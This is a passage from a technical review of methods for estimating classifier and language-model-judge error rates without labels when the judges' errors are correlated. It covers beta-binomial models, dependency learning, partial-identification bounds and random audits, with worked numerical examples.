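where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which each accepts false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation of their errors. A second model from another family may lower $\rho$ but have a higher error rate. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one type of probe, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims and pairs from different families accepted 8.9 percent. With the other type, the figures were 8.4 and 8.9 percent, so the more diverse pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, which makes family a poor guide to how much two models' errors overlap.

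Kohli's results support the same conclusion. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 to 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

Choosing models whose errors overlap less is more promising. The least correlated pair in Kohli's panel, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of only 0.16. If the whole panel's average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.20, the panel would have about 3.5 effective votes. Chen found that combining equally good models with less correlated errors was better than combining repeated answers from one model, which tend to contain the same mistakes. But an evaluator needs labelled items to measure these correlations, and the correlations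 may change under a shift.

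## How wrong is the estimate when errors are dependent, and can it be repaired?

When two classifiers share mistakes, both look more accurate than they are. In the three-classifier example, moderate sharing lowers one classifier's estimated error rate from 0.14 to 0.08. Several methods can reduce this bias, but each replaces conditional independence with another assumption about how the errors arise.

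### Two classifiers that share mistakes

The three classifiers had error rates of 0.14, 0.20 and 0.26. Suppose their sensitivities and specificities stay the same, but the errors of classifiers 1 and 2 now have a covariance of 0.04 within each class instead of zero. Classifiers 1 and 2 are then both wrong on 6.8 percent of items instead of 2.8 percent. Their errors have a correlation of 0.33 among positive items and 0.25 among negative ones. Such correlations are ordinary for language models. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 among false claims.

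Of the averages that the formulas use, only the covariance of classifiers 1 and 2 changes, from 0.1008 to 0.1408. The third moment $T$ stays the same because the extra term is 0.04 times classifier 3's average deviation from its own mean, which is zero. The same steps as before then give

$$r = \frac{0.01008^2}{0.1408\times0.084\times0.072} = 0.119, \qquad v = \frac{1}{4.119} = 0.243,$$

and a prevalence of 0.585, close to the true 0.6. The error rates are further off.

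| | True sensitivity, specificity | Estimated sensitivity, specificity | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.96, 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.080 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.147 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.67, 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.296 |

As in the earlier example of undetected dependence, all of these values are possible, so nothing warns the evaluator.

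The formulas assume that the label is the only reason two classifiers agree. When classifiers 1 and 2 agree more often, the formulas therefore raise the estimates of both their Youden indices by about 18 percent. Classifier 3 agrees with them only as often as before, which is less than expected if they were that accurate, so the formulas lower its estimated index. The estimate is therefore too optimistic if the deployed model is one of the dependent pair, and too pessimistic if it is the independent classifier.

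Dependence can also make the best classifier look like the worst. If classifiers 2 and 3 had the extra covariance of 0.04 instead, the estimated error rates of classifiers 1, 2 and 3 would be 0.209, 0.129 and 0.199, even though classifier 1 is the most accurate. Weaker dependence causes smaller errors in the estimates. An extra covariance of 0.01 between classifiers 1 and 2 lowers classifier 1's estimate to 0.124.

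### Ten answers from one model

An evaluator can ask one language model the same question several times and treat the answers as separate measurements, instead of using several classifiers. If the answers are independent given the label, three per item are enough to identify the prevalence and the model's two error rates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025, revised 2026) tested this independence assumption on 52,500 judgments.

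Seven open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters judged whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. People had already labelled each response. There were 150 items from a balanced collection, in which about half of the responses were correct, and 100 from a harder one, in which 24 were correct. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts: the benchmark's own, one that also asked for a difficulty rating, and one that withheld the reference answer. This gave 42 settings, one for each combination of model, prompt and collection.

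The ten answers to an item were usually nearly the same. Among balanced items with the same true label, the correlation between two answers to one item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten answers were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, by the same formula that gave about two effective votes for Kohli's nine judges. For Qwen3-32B under the benchmark's prompt, ten answers were equivalent to 1.34 independent ones, twenty would be equivalent to 1.37, and no number of answers could exceed 1.39. The correlation had no apparent relation to a model's size or family. The models' own difficulty ratings explained at most 35 percent of the excess variation between items.

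Zhang and Martinez then fitted a latent class model that assumes independence. It estimates the prevalence, the false acceptance rate (one minus the specificity) and the false rejection rate (one minus the sensitivity). In all 42 settings, its 95 percent interval for the false acceptance rate excluded the rate implied by the human labels. Zhang and Martinez call the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates the total error rate, which equals one minus the Youden index and is not the same as the risk. The model underestimated this sum in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31.

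An extreme case shows why the errors go in this direction. Suppose 30 percent of responses are correct, and a judge wrongly accepts 15 percent of the incorrect ones and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the correct ones. If the judge always repeats its first answer, every item gets either ten acceptances or none. If its errors were independent, a judge that sometimes made mistakes would give mixed verdicts on some items, so the model estimates that both error rates are zero. It estimates the prevalence as the share of items the judge accepts, 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 37.5 percent.

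### The beta-binomial repair

Zhang and Martinez's repair lets the judge find some items harder than others. Each item $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ that the judge accepts it, and the answers to that item are independent given $p_i$. This probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$p_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\kappa,\ (1-\mu)\kappa\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

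The mean $\mu$ is the sensitivity for positive items and one minus the specificity for negative ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers to the same item. If $\rho$ is zero, all items in a class have the same acceptance probability, and the model reduces to the independence model. If $\rho$ is high, the distribution of acceptance probabilities is U-shaped, so an accurate judge rejects most negative items almost every time but accepts a few almost every time.

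The extra unknown means that the evaluator needs more answers per item. With four answers, an item can have from zero to four acceptances, which gives four free frequencies for four unknowns. That isn't always enough, as Zhang and Martinez show with an example:

| | Prevalence | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Correlation | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
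| Solution 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Both solutions give exactly the same frequencies for four answers, although one implies an error rate more than twice the other's. Zhang and Martinez prove that five answers identify the unknowns for almost all parameter values, provided the judge has a positive Youden index. If the evaluator knows the correlation, three answers are enough.

The table shows how often each model's 95 percent intervals contained the value computed from human labels, and the average width of the intervals for the false acceptance rate.

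| Model and collection | Prevalence | False acceptance | False rejection | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, balanced | 62% | 0% | 24% | 0.04 |
| Independence, harder | 52% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Beta-binomial, balanced | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0.53 |
| Beta-binomial, harder | 90% | 57% | 67% | 0.38 |

The new intervals are much more reliable, but an interval of width 0.53 covers more than half the range of possible error rates. On the harder collection, most of the failures came from seven settings in which the judge had no reference answer and its Youden index was zero or negative. The method assumes a positive index, so it could not find the right solution there. In the other 35 settings, the intervals contained the false acceptance rate 31 times and the false rejection rate every time.

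Simulations show how much bias remains when the beta-binomial model is exactly right. They used a true total error rate of 0.25 and 250 items with ten answers each.

| Correlation between answers | Average estimate, independence | Average estimate, beta-binomial | Coverage, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 0.229 | 0.254 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.163 | 0.234 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 0.082 | 0.150 | 56% |
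| 0.90 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 36% |

The repair removes most of the bias at a correlation of 0.50 but little of it at 0.90, and six of the seven real models had correlations above 0.7 on the balanced collection with the benchmark's prompt. Coverage was better on the benchmark than in these simulations, but the two used different kinds of interval. Even for the best judges, those with Youden indices above 0.8, the estimated total error rate was off by an average of 0.10, when the true rate was below 0.2.

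Ten identical acceptances look the same whether the judge is consistently right or consistently wrong. The model therefore has to infer the number of consistently wrong items from the items with mixed answers, using the beta distribution. When the correlation is high, few items have mixed answers, and if the judge never changes its answer, no number of answers identifies the error rates. The model also assumes that the correlation is the same for positive and negative items.

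The study covers one kind of task and no proprietary models, so the correlations may differ for other tasks and for proprietary models. Zhang and Martinez also found some human labels hard to adjudicate, so part of the measured error may come from errors in the labels.

### What other repairs assume

With three binary classifiers, no equation is left over to estimate how much two of them depend on each other. An evaluator who knew that the extra covariance in the first example was 0.04 could subtract it and recover the correct error rates. Otherwise, repairing the estimate requires more classifiers, more answers or more assumptions, and usually several of these.

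| Repair | What it assumes instead of independence |
|---|---|
| Beta-binomial model | Acceptance probabilities in each class follow a beta distribution |
| Groups of classifiers | Errors are shared only within groups, through one hidden variable per group |
| Learned dependency graph | There are many classifiers, and few of them depend on each other directly |
| Median over triplets | Errors from dependent triplets don't move the median |
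| Hidden confounder | Quality affects the judges' scores more than any other shared cause does |

These assumptions are weaker than full independence in some respects, but someone still has to defend them for the data at hand.

### Groups of dependent classifiers

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, assume that the classifiers fall into groups. Each group has a hidden yes-or-no variable, which they compare to an unobserved teacher, and its members are noisy copies of that variable. The hidden variables are independent of each other given the label. A classifier's Youden index is then the product of two others:

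$$J_i = J_{\text{group}} \times J_{i\mid\text{group}}.$$

The first factor measures how well the hidden variable tracks the label, and the second how well the classifier tracks the hidden variable.

The earlier example with sarcastic reviews fits this model. Positive wording matches a favourable opinion in 90 percent of reviews, so the wording has an index of 0.8. Each classifier reads the wording correctly 90 percent of the time, so its index for reading the wording is also 0.8. The product is 0.64, which corresponds to the correct error rate of 0.18. To find the first factor, however, the evaluator would need at least two other groups of classifiers that use different evidence, such as star ratings or product returns. If every classifier reads only the wording, they form a single group, and the evaluator can't tell the group's hidden variable from the label. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge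 that their model is not identifiable in general.

To find the groups without labels, they use the rule that $c_{ij}c_{kl} = c_{il}c_{kj}$ when all four classifiers come from different groups. For each pair they compute

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k,l\neq i,j}\left|c_{ij}c_{kl}-c_{il}c_{kj}\right|,$$

and put pairs with high scores in the same group. They then apply a method for independent classifiers twice, first within each group and then to the estimated hidden variables.

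Finding the groups takes many classifiers. With four, two groupings can fit the data equally well but imply different error rates, as with populations A and B in the earlier discussion of fit tests. Jaffe and colleagues prove that their scores separate the groups under certain conditions. For example, if every Youden index is just above 0.6 and errors within a group have a correlation of about 0.8, the guarantee requires at least 13 groups of equal size. The method may still work with fewer, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

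In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method's combined predictions were close to the best possible when the one dependent group had at most six members. They got worse as the group grew to ten, because the method no longer identified the group correctly. Jaffe and colleagues also tested the method on data from a competition to detect cancer mutations, in which one dataset had 124 classifiers. On three datasets, the balanced error of the combined predictions was 1.6, 2.3 and 1.8 percent, compared with 1.7, 2.8 and 2.3 percent for a method that assumes independence. These results are only indirect evidence of how accurate the estimated error rates are, because they measure the quality of the combined predictions.

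### Many sources with few dependencies

Researchers in weak supervision face the same problem when they build training data. They label items automatically with rules such as "if the word 'married' appears between two names, the people are a couple". They estimate each rule's accuracy without hand-made labels and combine the rules' outputs. Different people often write nearly identical rules, which make the same mistakes.

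According to *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022), early systems relied on users to specify which rules depended on each other. This is hard, so researchers began to learn the dependencies from the rules' outputs. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) proposed one such method and found that the learned dependencies improved performance in real applications.

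*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) identifies dependencies between sources from the inverse of their covariance matrix. If the label were among the variables, an entry of this inverse would be zero whenever two sources were independent given the label and all the other sources. Leaving out the hidden label adds a rank-one matrix that affects every entry. The method therefore splits the observed inverse into a sparse matrix that shows the dependencies and a rank-one matrix that shows the label's effect.

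This split is unique only under conditions that include a large number of sources. In Varma and colleagues' guarantee, the number $m$ must satisfy

$$m \geq 40.96\,d^2\left(\frac{c_{\max}\,a_{\max}}{c_{\min}\,a_{\min}}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the largest number of other sources that any source depends on. The fraction compares the largest and smallest covariances of the sources with each other ($c$) and with the label ($a$). Even if the fraction is one and no source depends on more than one other, the guarantee requires 41 sources. A weak supervision project may have hundreds of rules, but a panel of language models seldom has 41 judges, and most of its members may depend on most of the others. On real tasks, modelling the learned dependencies improved the F1 score by up to 4.64 points out of 100 over assuming independence.

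### Medians, and what a few labels are worth

In *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) propose a way to correct the estimate without identifying the dependent pairs. They estimate a classifier's accuracy separately from each triplet that includes it, then take the median of these estimates.

Suppose six classifiers each have an error rate of 0.20 on both classes, and classifiers 1 and 2 have an extra covariance of 0.04 within each class. Classifier 1 belongs to ten triplets. The four that include classifier 2 give an estimate of 0.14 for classifier 1's error rate, and the other six give the correct 0.20, so the median is 0.20. With only four classifiers, two of classifier 1's three triplets would include classifier 2, and the median would be 0.14.

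Chen and colleagues prove that the median of the triplet estimates is unbiased in large samples if there are more than five classifiers and fewer than $(m-1)(m-2)/4$ dependent pairs among the $m$ classifiers. They assume that each classifier depends on at most one other, and that this dependence makes the pair agree more often. Language-model judges usually violate the first assumption. If nearly every pair shares some mistakes, nearly every triplet estimate is biased, so the median is biased too.

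Without the correction, dependence leaves a bias that more unlabelled data cannot remove. The bound on this bias is proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ is now the number of dependent pairs. Labels avoid the bias because they let the evaluator compare each classifier directly with the truth, even if its errors depend on those of the others. Each labelled item replaces only a constant number of unlabelled ones when the classifiers are independent (fewer than five in Chen and colleagues' simulations), but when they are dependent, that number increases with the size of the unlabelled sample.

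They measured the difference on 50,000 film reviews, using simple rules that looked for positive or negative words. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, the combined rules had an F1 score of 64.8 out of 100, and the median correction raised it to 68.1. With labels for the same reviews, the score was 71.8. Far fewer labels were enough to match the unlabelled methods:

| Labelled reviews | F1 score from these labels alone | F1 score with 40,000 unlabelled reviews added |
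|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| 80 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 120 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| 400 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

Without the correction, 40,000 unlabelled reviews were about as useful as 40 labelled ones, and with it they were slightly less useful than 120 labelled ones. Chen and colleagues expected the correction to be incomplete, because real rules have many small dependencies. The scores measure how well the combined rules classify reviews, so the comparison could be different for estimating one model's error rate.

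### A shared cause as a second hidden variable

Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, is for panels of language-model judges that respond to something besides quality, such as the length of an answer. One version, for yes-or-no verdicts, sorts items into four hidden classes, good or bad and affected or unaffected by this shared cause. It first looks for direct dependencies between judges with a method like that of Varma and colleagues, and uses the result to divide the judges into three groups that should be independent given the hidden class. A tensor decomposition then gives the judges' average verdicts in each class. The other version, for numerical scores, assumes that all the scores and hidden variables follow a joint normal distribution. Third moments then carry no information, so this version uses only covariances. It also assumes that quality and the other shared causes affect the judges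 in unrelated patterns.

Neither decomposition shows which hidden variable is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume by default that it is the one behind the strongest shared variation in the scores. This assumption is plausible if the judges are mostly good and their biases differ. It fails for the classifiers that misread sarcasm, because the wording explains more of their agreement than the opinion does. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify quality, or choosing the hidden variable that affects all judges about equally.

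They tested the method on 12 benchmarks with between 11 and 20 small models as judges. On the six with numerical scores, it had the lowest average error every time. The largest improvement was 26.8 percent over the majority vote, on a benchmark where it improved on the simple average by only 9 percent. The results for yes-or-no tasks and preferences depended more on the version, as these four benchmarks show:

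| Benchmark | Majority vote | Covariance version | Tensor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Better of two answers (PKU) | 70.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Preferences on Reddit (SHP) | 62.6% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

On SHP, the two versions differ by 15 percentage points, and the covariance version is less accurate than the majority vote. An evaluator without labels would have to choose between the two versions based on which assumptions seem more plausible. The benchmarks tested only the combined verdicts, so they don't show whether the estimated error rates of individual judges were correct.

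### Dependence that differs between classes

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give each pair of judges its own dependence, called a coupling, which can differ between positive and negative items. They describe an example in which each judge says yes to half of the items in each class, so no judge is better than chance. But on positive items nearly all the judges give the same answer, whether yes or no, and on negative items they split about evenly. With enough judges, an analyst who looks at how strongly they agree can classify almost every item correctly, while one who assumes independence learns nothing from the votes, however many judges there are.

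Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove a version of this result in which every judge is better than chance. For some positive items, most judges agree on the wrong answer, and a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as strong evidence. If the couplings are the same in both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but estimates of the weights must account for the dependence.

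This flexibility uses up the equations that an evaluator could otherwise use to test the model. The table gives the number of unknowns for binary judges, including the prevalence.

| Judges | Free frequencies | Unknowns, independence | Unknowns, same couplings in both classes | Unknowns, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
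| 6 | 63 | 13 | 28 | 43 |

With four judges, the version with the same couplings in both classes has no spare equations to test it with, and the version with different couplings has more unknowns than equations. With six judges, the version with different couplings has 20 spare equations, but it still allows dependence only between pairs of judges. On Chen's mathematics problems, all 67 language models failed together more than twice as often as a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted, which suggests that allowing only pairwise dependence can be too restrictive for language models.

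## What can be concluded when independence cannot be defended?

Without the independence assumption, unlabelled outputs no longer determine a classifier's error rate. An evaluator who knows something about the accuracy of one classifier or judge can still limit the error rate to a range, but that range is often wide. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen target items usually gives a much narrower range.

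### Limits on how often a judge is mistaken

Suppose a language-model judge marks 15 percent of a deployed model's answers as wrong, and we know only that at most 5 percent of its verdicts are mistaken. The model's true error rate is then between 10 percent, if 5 percent of the answers are correct but marked wrong, and 20 percent, if 5 percent are wrong but marked correct.

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, study ranges of this kind. If the observed share is $Q$ and at most a share $\lambda$ of the observations are faulty, the true share lies between $Q-\lambda$ and $Q+\lambda$. They call this case, in which any of the observations can be faulty, corrupted sampling.

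The range is narrower if the faults strike at random. Suppose the judge is otherwise perfect, but a software fault replaces its verdicts on a random 5 percent of the answers with arbitrary ones. The other 95 percent are then representative of all the answers, and the true error rate $R$ satisfies

$$\frac{Q-\lambda}{1-\lambda} \leq R \leq \frac{Q}{1-\lambda},$$

which gives 0.105 to 0.158. Both formulas appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), which calls this second case contaminated sampling. A real judge's mistakes probably cluster on difficult answers, so the wider range is safer. Horowitz and Manski argue that when the assumptions give only a range, researchers should estimate the range and not pick a single number from it.

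Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, shows how to use more detailed knowledge about the mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $t$ the share of right answers that it accepts. The judge then rejects a share

$$Q = sR + (1-t)(1-R)$$

of all answers. Anything we know about $s$ and $t$ restricts $R$. For example, suppose the judge checks computer programs and rejects one only when it fails a valid test, so $t$ is 1. If the judge also catches at least three quarters of the faulty programs, an observed rejection rate of 15 percent means that the true error rate is between 15 and 20 percent.

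### Two classifiers that disagree

If two binary classifiers disagree on a share $d$ of items and are both wrong on a share $e_{12}$, their error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ satisfy a rearranged form of Platanios and colleagues' agreement equation:

$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2e_{12}.$$

The error rates therefore sum to at least $d$. In the example with three classifiers, classifiers 1 and 2 disagree on 28.4 percent of items, so at least one of them has an error rate of 0.142 or more. This bound holds however strongly their mistakes are correlated, and we can compute it without labels.

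All three classifiers agree on 5,140 of the 10,000 items. At least one is wrong on each of the other 4,860, so their error rates sum to at least 0.486 and average at least 0.162. The true average is 0.20. Corrada-Emmanuel's alarms rely on the same kind of reasoning. Without outside information, there is no useful upper limit on the average error rate, because all three could be wrong on every item where they agree.

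An upper limit becomes possible if we know one classifier's error rate. The share of items on which both are wrong can't be negative, and it can't exceed either error rate. If classifier 2's error rate is $e$, it follows that

$$|d-e| \leq e_1 \leq d+e.$$

With $d = 0.284$ and $e = 0.20$, classifier 1's error rate is between 0.084 and 0.484. At the lower end the classifiers never make the same mistake, and at the upper end classifier 1 repeats every mistake that classifier 2 makes. If we know only that classifier 2's error rate is between 0.15 and 0.25, the range for classifier 1 widens to between 0.034 and 0.534.

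### Imperfect reference tests

Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new test against an older reference test that also makes mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) derives the possible values of the new test's sensitivity and specificity when those of the reference test are known, allowing any dependence between the two tests' mistakes. The ranges are sharp, meaning every value in them is compatible with the data and the assumptions.

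In one of Obradović's examples, the reference test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and a new test disagrees with it on 10 percent of patients. The new test's sensitivity and specificity can then both be as low as 0.8 or as high as 1. The new test may therefore be better than the reference, which a conventional study could never show because it counts every disagreement as the new test's mistake.

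If we know that classifier 2's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the method bounds classifier 1's sensitivity between 0.61 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.37 and 0.87. Classifier 1's sensitivity and specificity rise and fall together, and its overall error rate still ranges from 0.084 to 0.484. In this example, knowing classifier 2's accuracy on each class narrows that range no further than knowing classifier 2's overall accuracy did.

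Obradović narrows the range by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree": when the reference is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. This assumption is plausible when both tests use the same kind of sample. In the example with the 0.9 reference, it lowers the upper limit for the new test's sensitivity and specificity from 1 to 0.9.

The table shows how assumptions about shared mistakes change the range for classifier 1, if classifier 2's error rate is 0.20 on both classes.

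| Assumption | Range for classifier 1's error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.084 to 0.484 |
| Within each class, the errors are independent or positively correlated | 0.14 to 0.484 |
| Classifier 1 repeats at least half of classifier 2's mistakes | 0.284 to 0.484 |

The lower limit in the second row is the estimate obtained by assuming independence. An evaluator who thinks the mistakes are positively correlated, but doesn't know how strongly, should therefore treat that estimate as the lowest the error rate could be. The range in the last row excludes the true error rate of 0.14 because that row's assumption is false for these classifiers, whose errors are independent.

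The stronger assumption can hold for language-model judges, but only by a small margin. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 28 percent of items, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel on MNLI. Each then repeats about 56 percent of the other's mistakes. With error rates of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.25, the figure is only about 33 percent.

Obradović applied the method to a widely used rapid Covid-19 test. In the manufacturer's study, the test missed 15.4 percent of the infections that PCR detected. PCR itself misses some infections, often because the swab picked up no virus. If PCR detects 90 percent of infections and gives no false positives, the rapid test detects at least 0.846 × 0.9 = 76.1 percent of infections, so it misses between 20 and 23.9 percent. Even the lower limit is above the published figure. The range is narrow because few people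 tested positive on the rapid test alone.

The method depends on knowing how accurate the reference is. Obradović acknowledges that this can seem circular, since measuring the reference's accuracy requires another reference. That accuracy can also be estimated from laboratory samples with known contents, from autopsies, or with methods such as Hui and Walter's, which requires its own assumptions.

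### Panels of language models with arbitrary dependence

If no judge's accuracy is known, a panel's verdicts do not limit the prevalence at all. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for any number of models and prompts when their errors can depend on each other in any way. Suppose the judges' verdicts have the same joint distribution on positive items as on negative ones. The verdicts are then unrelated to the truth, and any prevalence between 0 and 1 fits them perfectly.

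It doesn't help to assume that the judges say "yes" at least as often on positive items as on negative ones, because the two rates could still be equal. Larger samples don't help either. If a method always returns an interval, and its 95 percent intervals are valid under these assumptions, it must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90 percent of the time.

This result applies to a deployed model's risk. If the judges decide whether each of the model's answers is wrong, the prevalence of wrong answers is the risk under 0/1 loss. Even with a hundred judges, the risk could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1 unless the evaluator knows something about how the judges err. The judges' own error rates are also unidentified, although disagreement among the judges still limits them.

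The missing information can come from a validation sample in which people have labelled the items. Suppose the sample shows that a judge's sensitivity is at least $a$ and its specificity at least $b$. If it says "yes" on a share $m$ of the target items, the prevalence $\theta$ satisfies

$$\frac{m+b-1}{b} \leq \theta \leq \frac{m}{a}.$$

For example, if a judge rejects 20 percent of a model's answers, catches at least 80 percent of the wrong ones and accepts at least 90 percent of the right ones, the model's error rate is between 11 and 25 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise uses a judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate.

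Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,000 texts that experts had labelled as toxic or not, with GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 as judges. The true prevalence was 0.65.

| Information used | Range for the prevalence |
|---|---|
| Verdicts alone | 0 to 1 |
| Number of "yes" votes and the judges' average accuracy | 0.348 to 0.731 |
| Each judge's verdicts and accuracy | 0.497 to 0.707 |
| The same, allowing for sampling error in the accuracies | 0.468 to 0.744 |

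Keeping track of which judge gave which verdict almost halves the range, because GPT-4 is much more accurate than Claude-2 and a count of votes treats them alike. In a larger collection of 28,194 texts, only the counts were available, and the range was 0.554 to 1.

The ranges are wide partly because the method treats the measured accuracies only as lower limits. GPT-4 classified 56.2 percent of the texts as toxic, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. An evaluator who treated these two accuracies as exact would get the correct prevalence of 0.65 from the equation. Under a shift, however, exact values are much harder to defend than cautious lower limits.

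When several models each answer several versions of the same question, an evaluator should also record which models agree on which versions. Suppose that, in validation, items are positive at least 90 percent of the time when two trusted judges both say "yes" on at least three of five versions. If this pattern occurs on 40 percent of the target items, the prevalence is at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A total of six "yes" votes is not enough to identify the pattern, because it could also come from one unreliable judge that always says "yes" and another that says it once. If the evaluator searches many patterns for the best bound, the validation has to account for that search.

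All these limits assume that the judges' accuracies measured in validation still hold on the target. Comparing several judges partly tests this assumption. If one judge's verdicts imply an error rate below 0.10 and another's imply one above 0.20, at least one of the measured accuracies no longer holds.

### Carrying a judge's error rates to another agent

A common way to evaluate AI agents is to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once, then use them to correct the success rate of every agent. Ameur and colleagues derive the bias that results when the judge is less accurate on some agents' work. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity were $s_0$ and $t_0$ in the original measurement but are $s$ and $t$ for a new agent with success rate $\theta$. In a large sample, the corrected success rate is wrong by

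$$\frac{\theta(s-s_0) + (1-\theta)(t_0-t)}{s_0+t_0-1}.$$

For example, suppose both original rates were 0.9, but the new agent works in longer sequences of steps, and the judge recognises only 70 percent of its successes. If the agent succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, the bias is 0.6 × (−0.2)/0.8 = −0.15, so the corrected success rate is 45 percent. If the judge kept its original accuracy on another agent that succeeds on 50 percent of tasks, that agent would rank higher.

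Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised between 84 and 88 percent of successes when the agents took few steps, but only 18 to 48 percent when they took many. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and it doesn't show that the greater number of steps itself caused the decline.

In the paper's simulation with four agents, the usual correction was off by up to 0.245 and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of task would fix this, but it takes many labels. With 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, 600 labels gave enough data only for combinations that cover 21 percent of the target. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 0.077. Labelling a random 12 percent of the new agent's runs reduced the average error to about 0.02.

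If there are no labels for some kinds of task, an evaluator can still report a range. In one example, labels cover 80 percent of an agent's runs, and the labeled successes make up 44.5 percent of all runs. The other 20 percent could range from all failures to all successes, so the overall success rate is between 44.5 and 64.5 percent. The true rate was 52.5 percent. Assuming the judge was as accurate on long runs as on short ones gave an estimate of 43.1 percent, which is below the range.

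Ameur and colleagues treat dependence between judges in a similar way. They limit how far the covariances and third moment of three judges' verdicts can be from the values implied by independence, and keep every success rate compatible with that limit. In an example with a true rate of 0.525, assuming independence gave an estimate of 0.502. The correct limit on dependence gave a range from 0.413 to 0.597, and a limit half as large gave 0.457 to 0.547.

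The limit on the dependence has to come from outside the data, because with three judges there is no spare equation for estimating it. In the example, the limit was correct because the researchers had created the dependence themselves.

They also compared the three-judge method with an audit as they increased the dependence. The method's average error in the agent's success rate rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343, while the average error of a random audit of 10 percent of the runs stayed between 0.0062 and 0.0096. So the audit was about as accurate as the three judges even when dependence was weak. Estimates of the judges' own error rates can be much further off than estimates of the success rate. In the earlier example with a covariance of 0.04, the estimated prevalence was off by 0.015, but classifier 1's estimated error rate was off by 0.06.

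The main results are semi-synthetic, so they show what happens when dependence has the simulated form, but they don't measure how large the dependence is for real judges and agents. Ameur and colleagues say a test with real agents and live judges is still needed.

### What a random audit costs

An audit needs no assumption about how the target differs from the source or how classifiers' errors are related, because people label a random sample of the target itself. If the true error rate is $e$, the number of labels needed to estimate it to within $h$ at 95 percent confidence is about

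$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,e(1-e)}{h^2}.$$

For classifier 1, whose error rate is 0.14, a margin of 0.03 requires about 514 labels. This number hardly depends on whether the target contains ten thousand items or ten million. A margin of 0.01 requires about 4,600 labels. With only 100 labels, the margin is about 0.07, which still locates the error rate far more precisely than the range from 0.084 to 0.484.

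The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose the items, or label only those that users complain about, the calculation doesn't apply. The target distribution also has to stay the same, because an audit from March doesn't measure the error rate in June.

Evaluators who check the results repeatedly and stop when the answer looks clear need wider intervals. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, ordinary 95 percent intervals, recalculated after each of 3,000 runs, contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 percent of trials. A confidence sequence, which allows for repeated checks, did so in 99.5 percent of trials.

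Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that nothing can substitute for such a sample when a language model is used to measure something in text. They found that without the sample, the choice of model or the wording of the prompt could change the size and even the sign of an estimated effect, and nothing showed which estimate was right.

### Adding a judge to the audit

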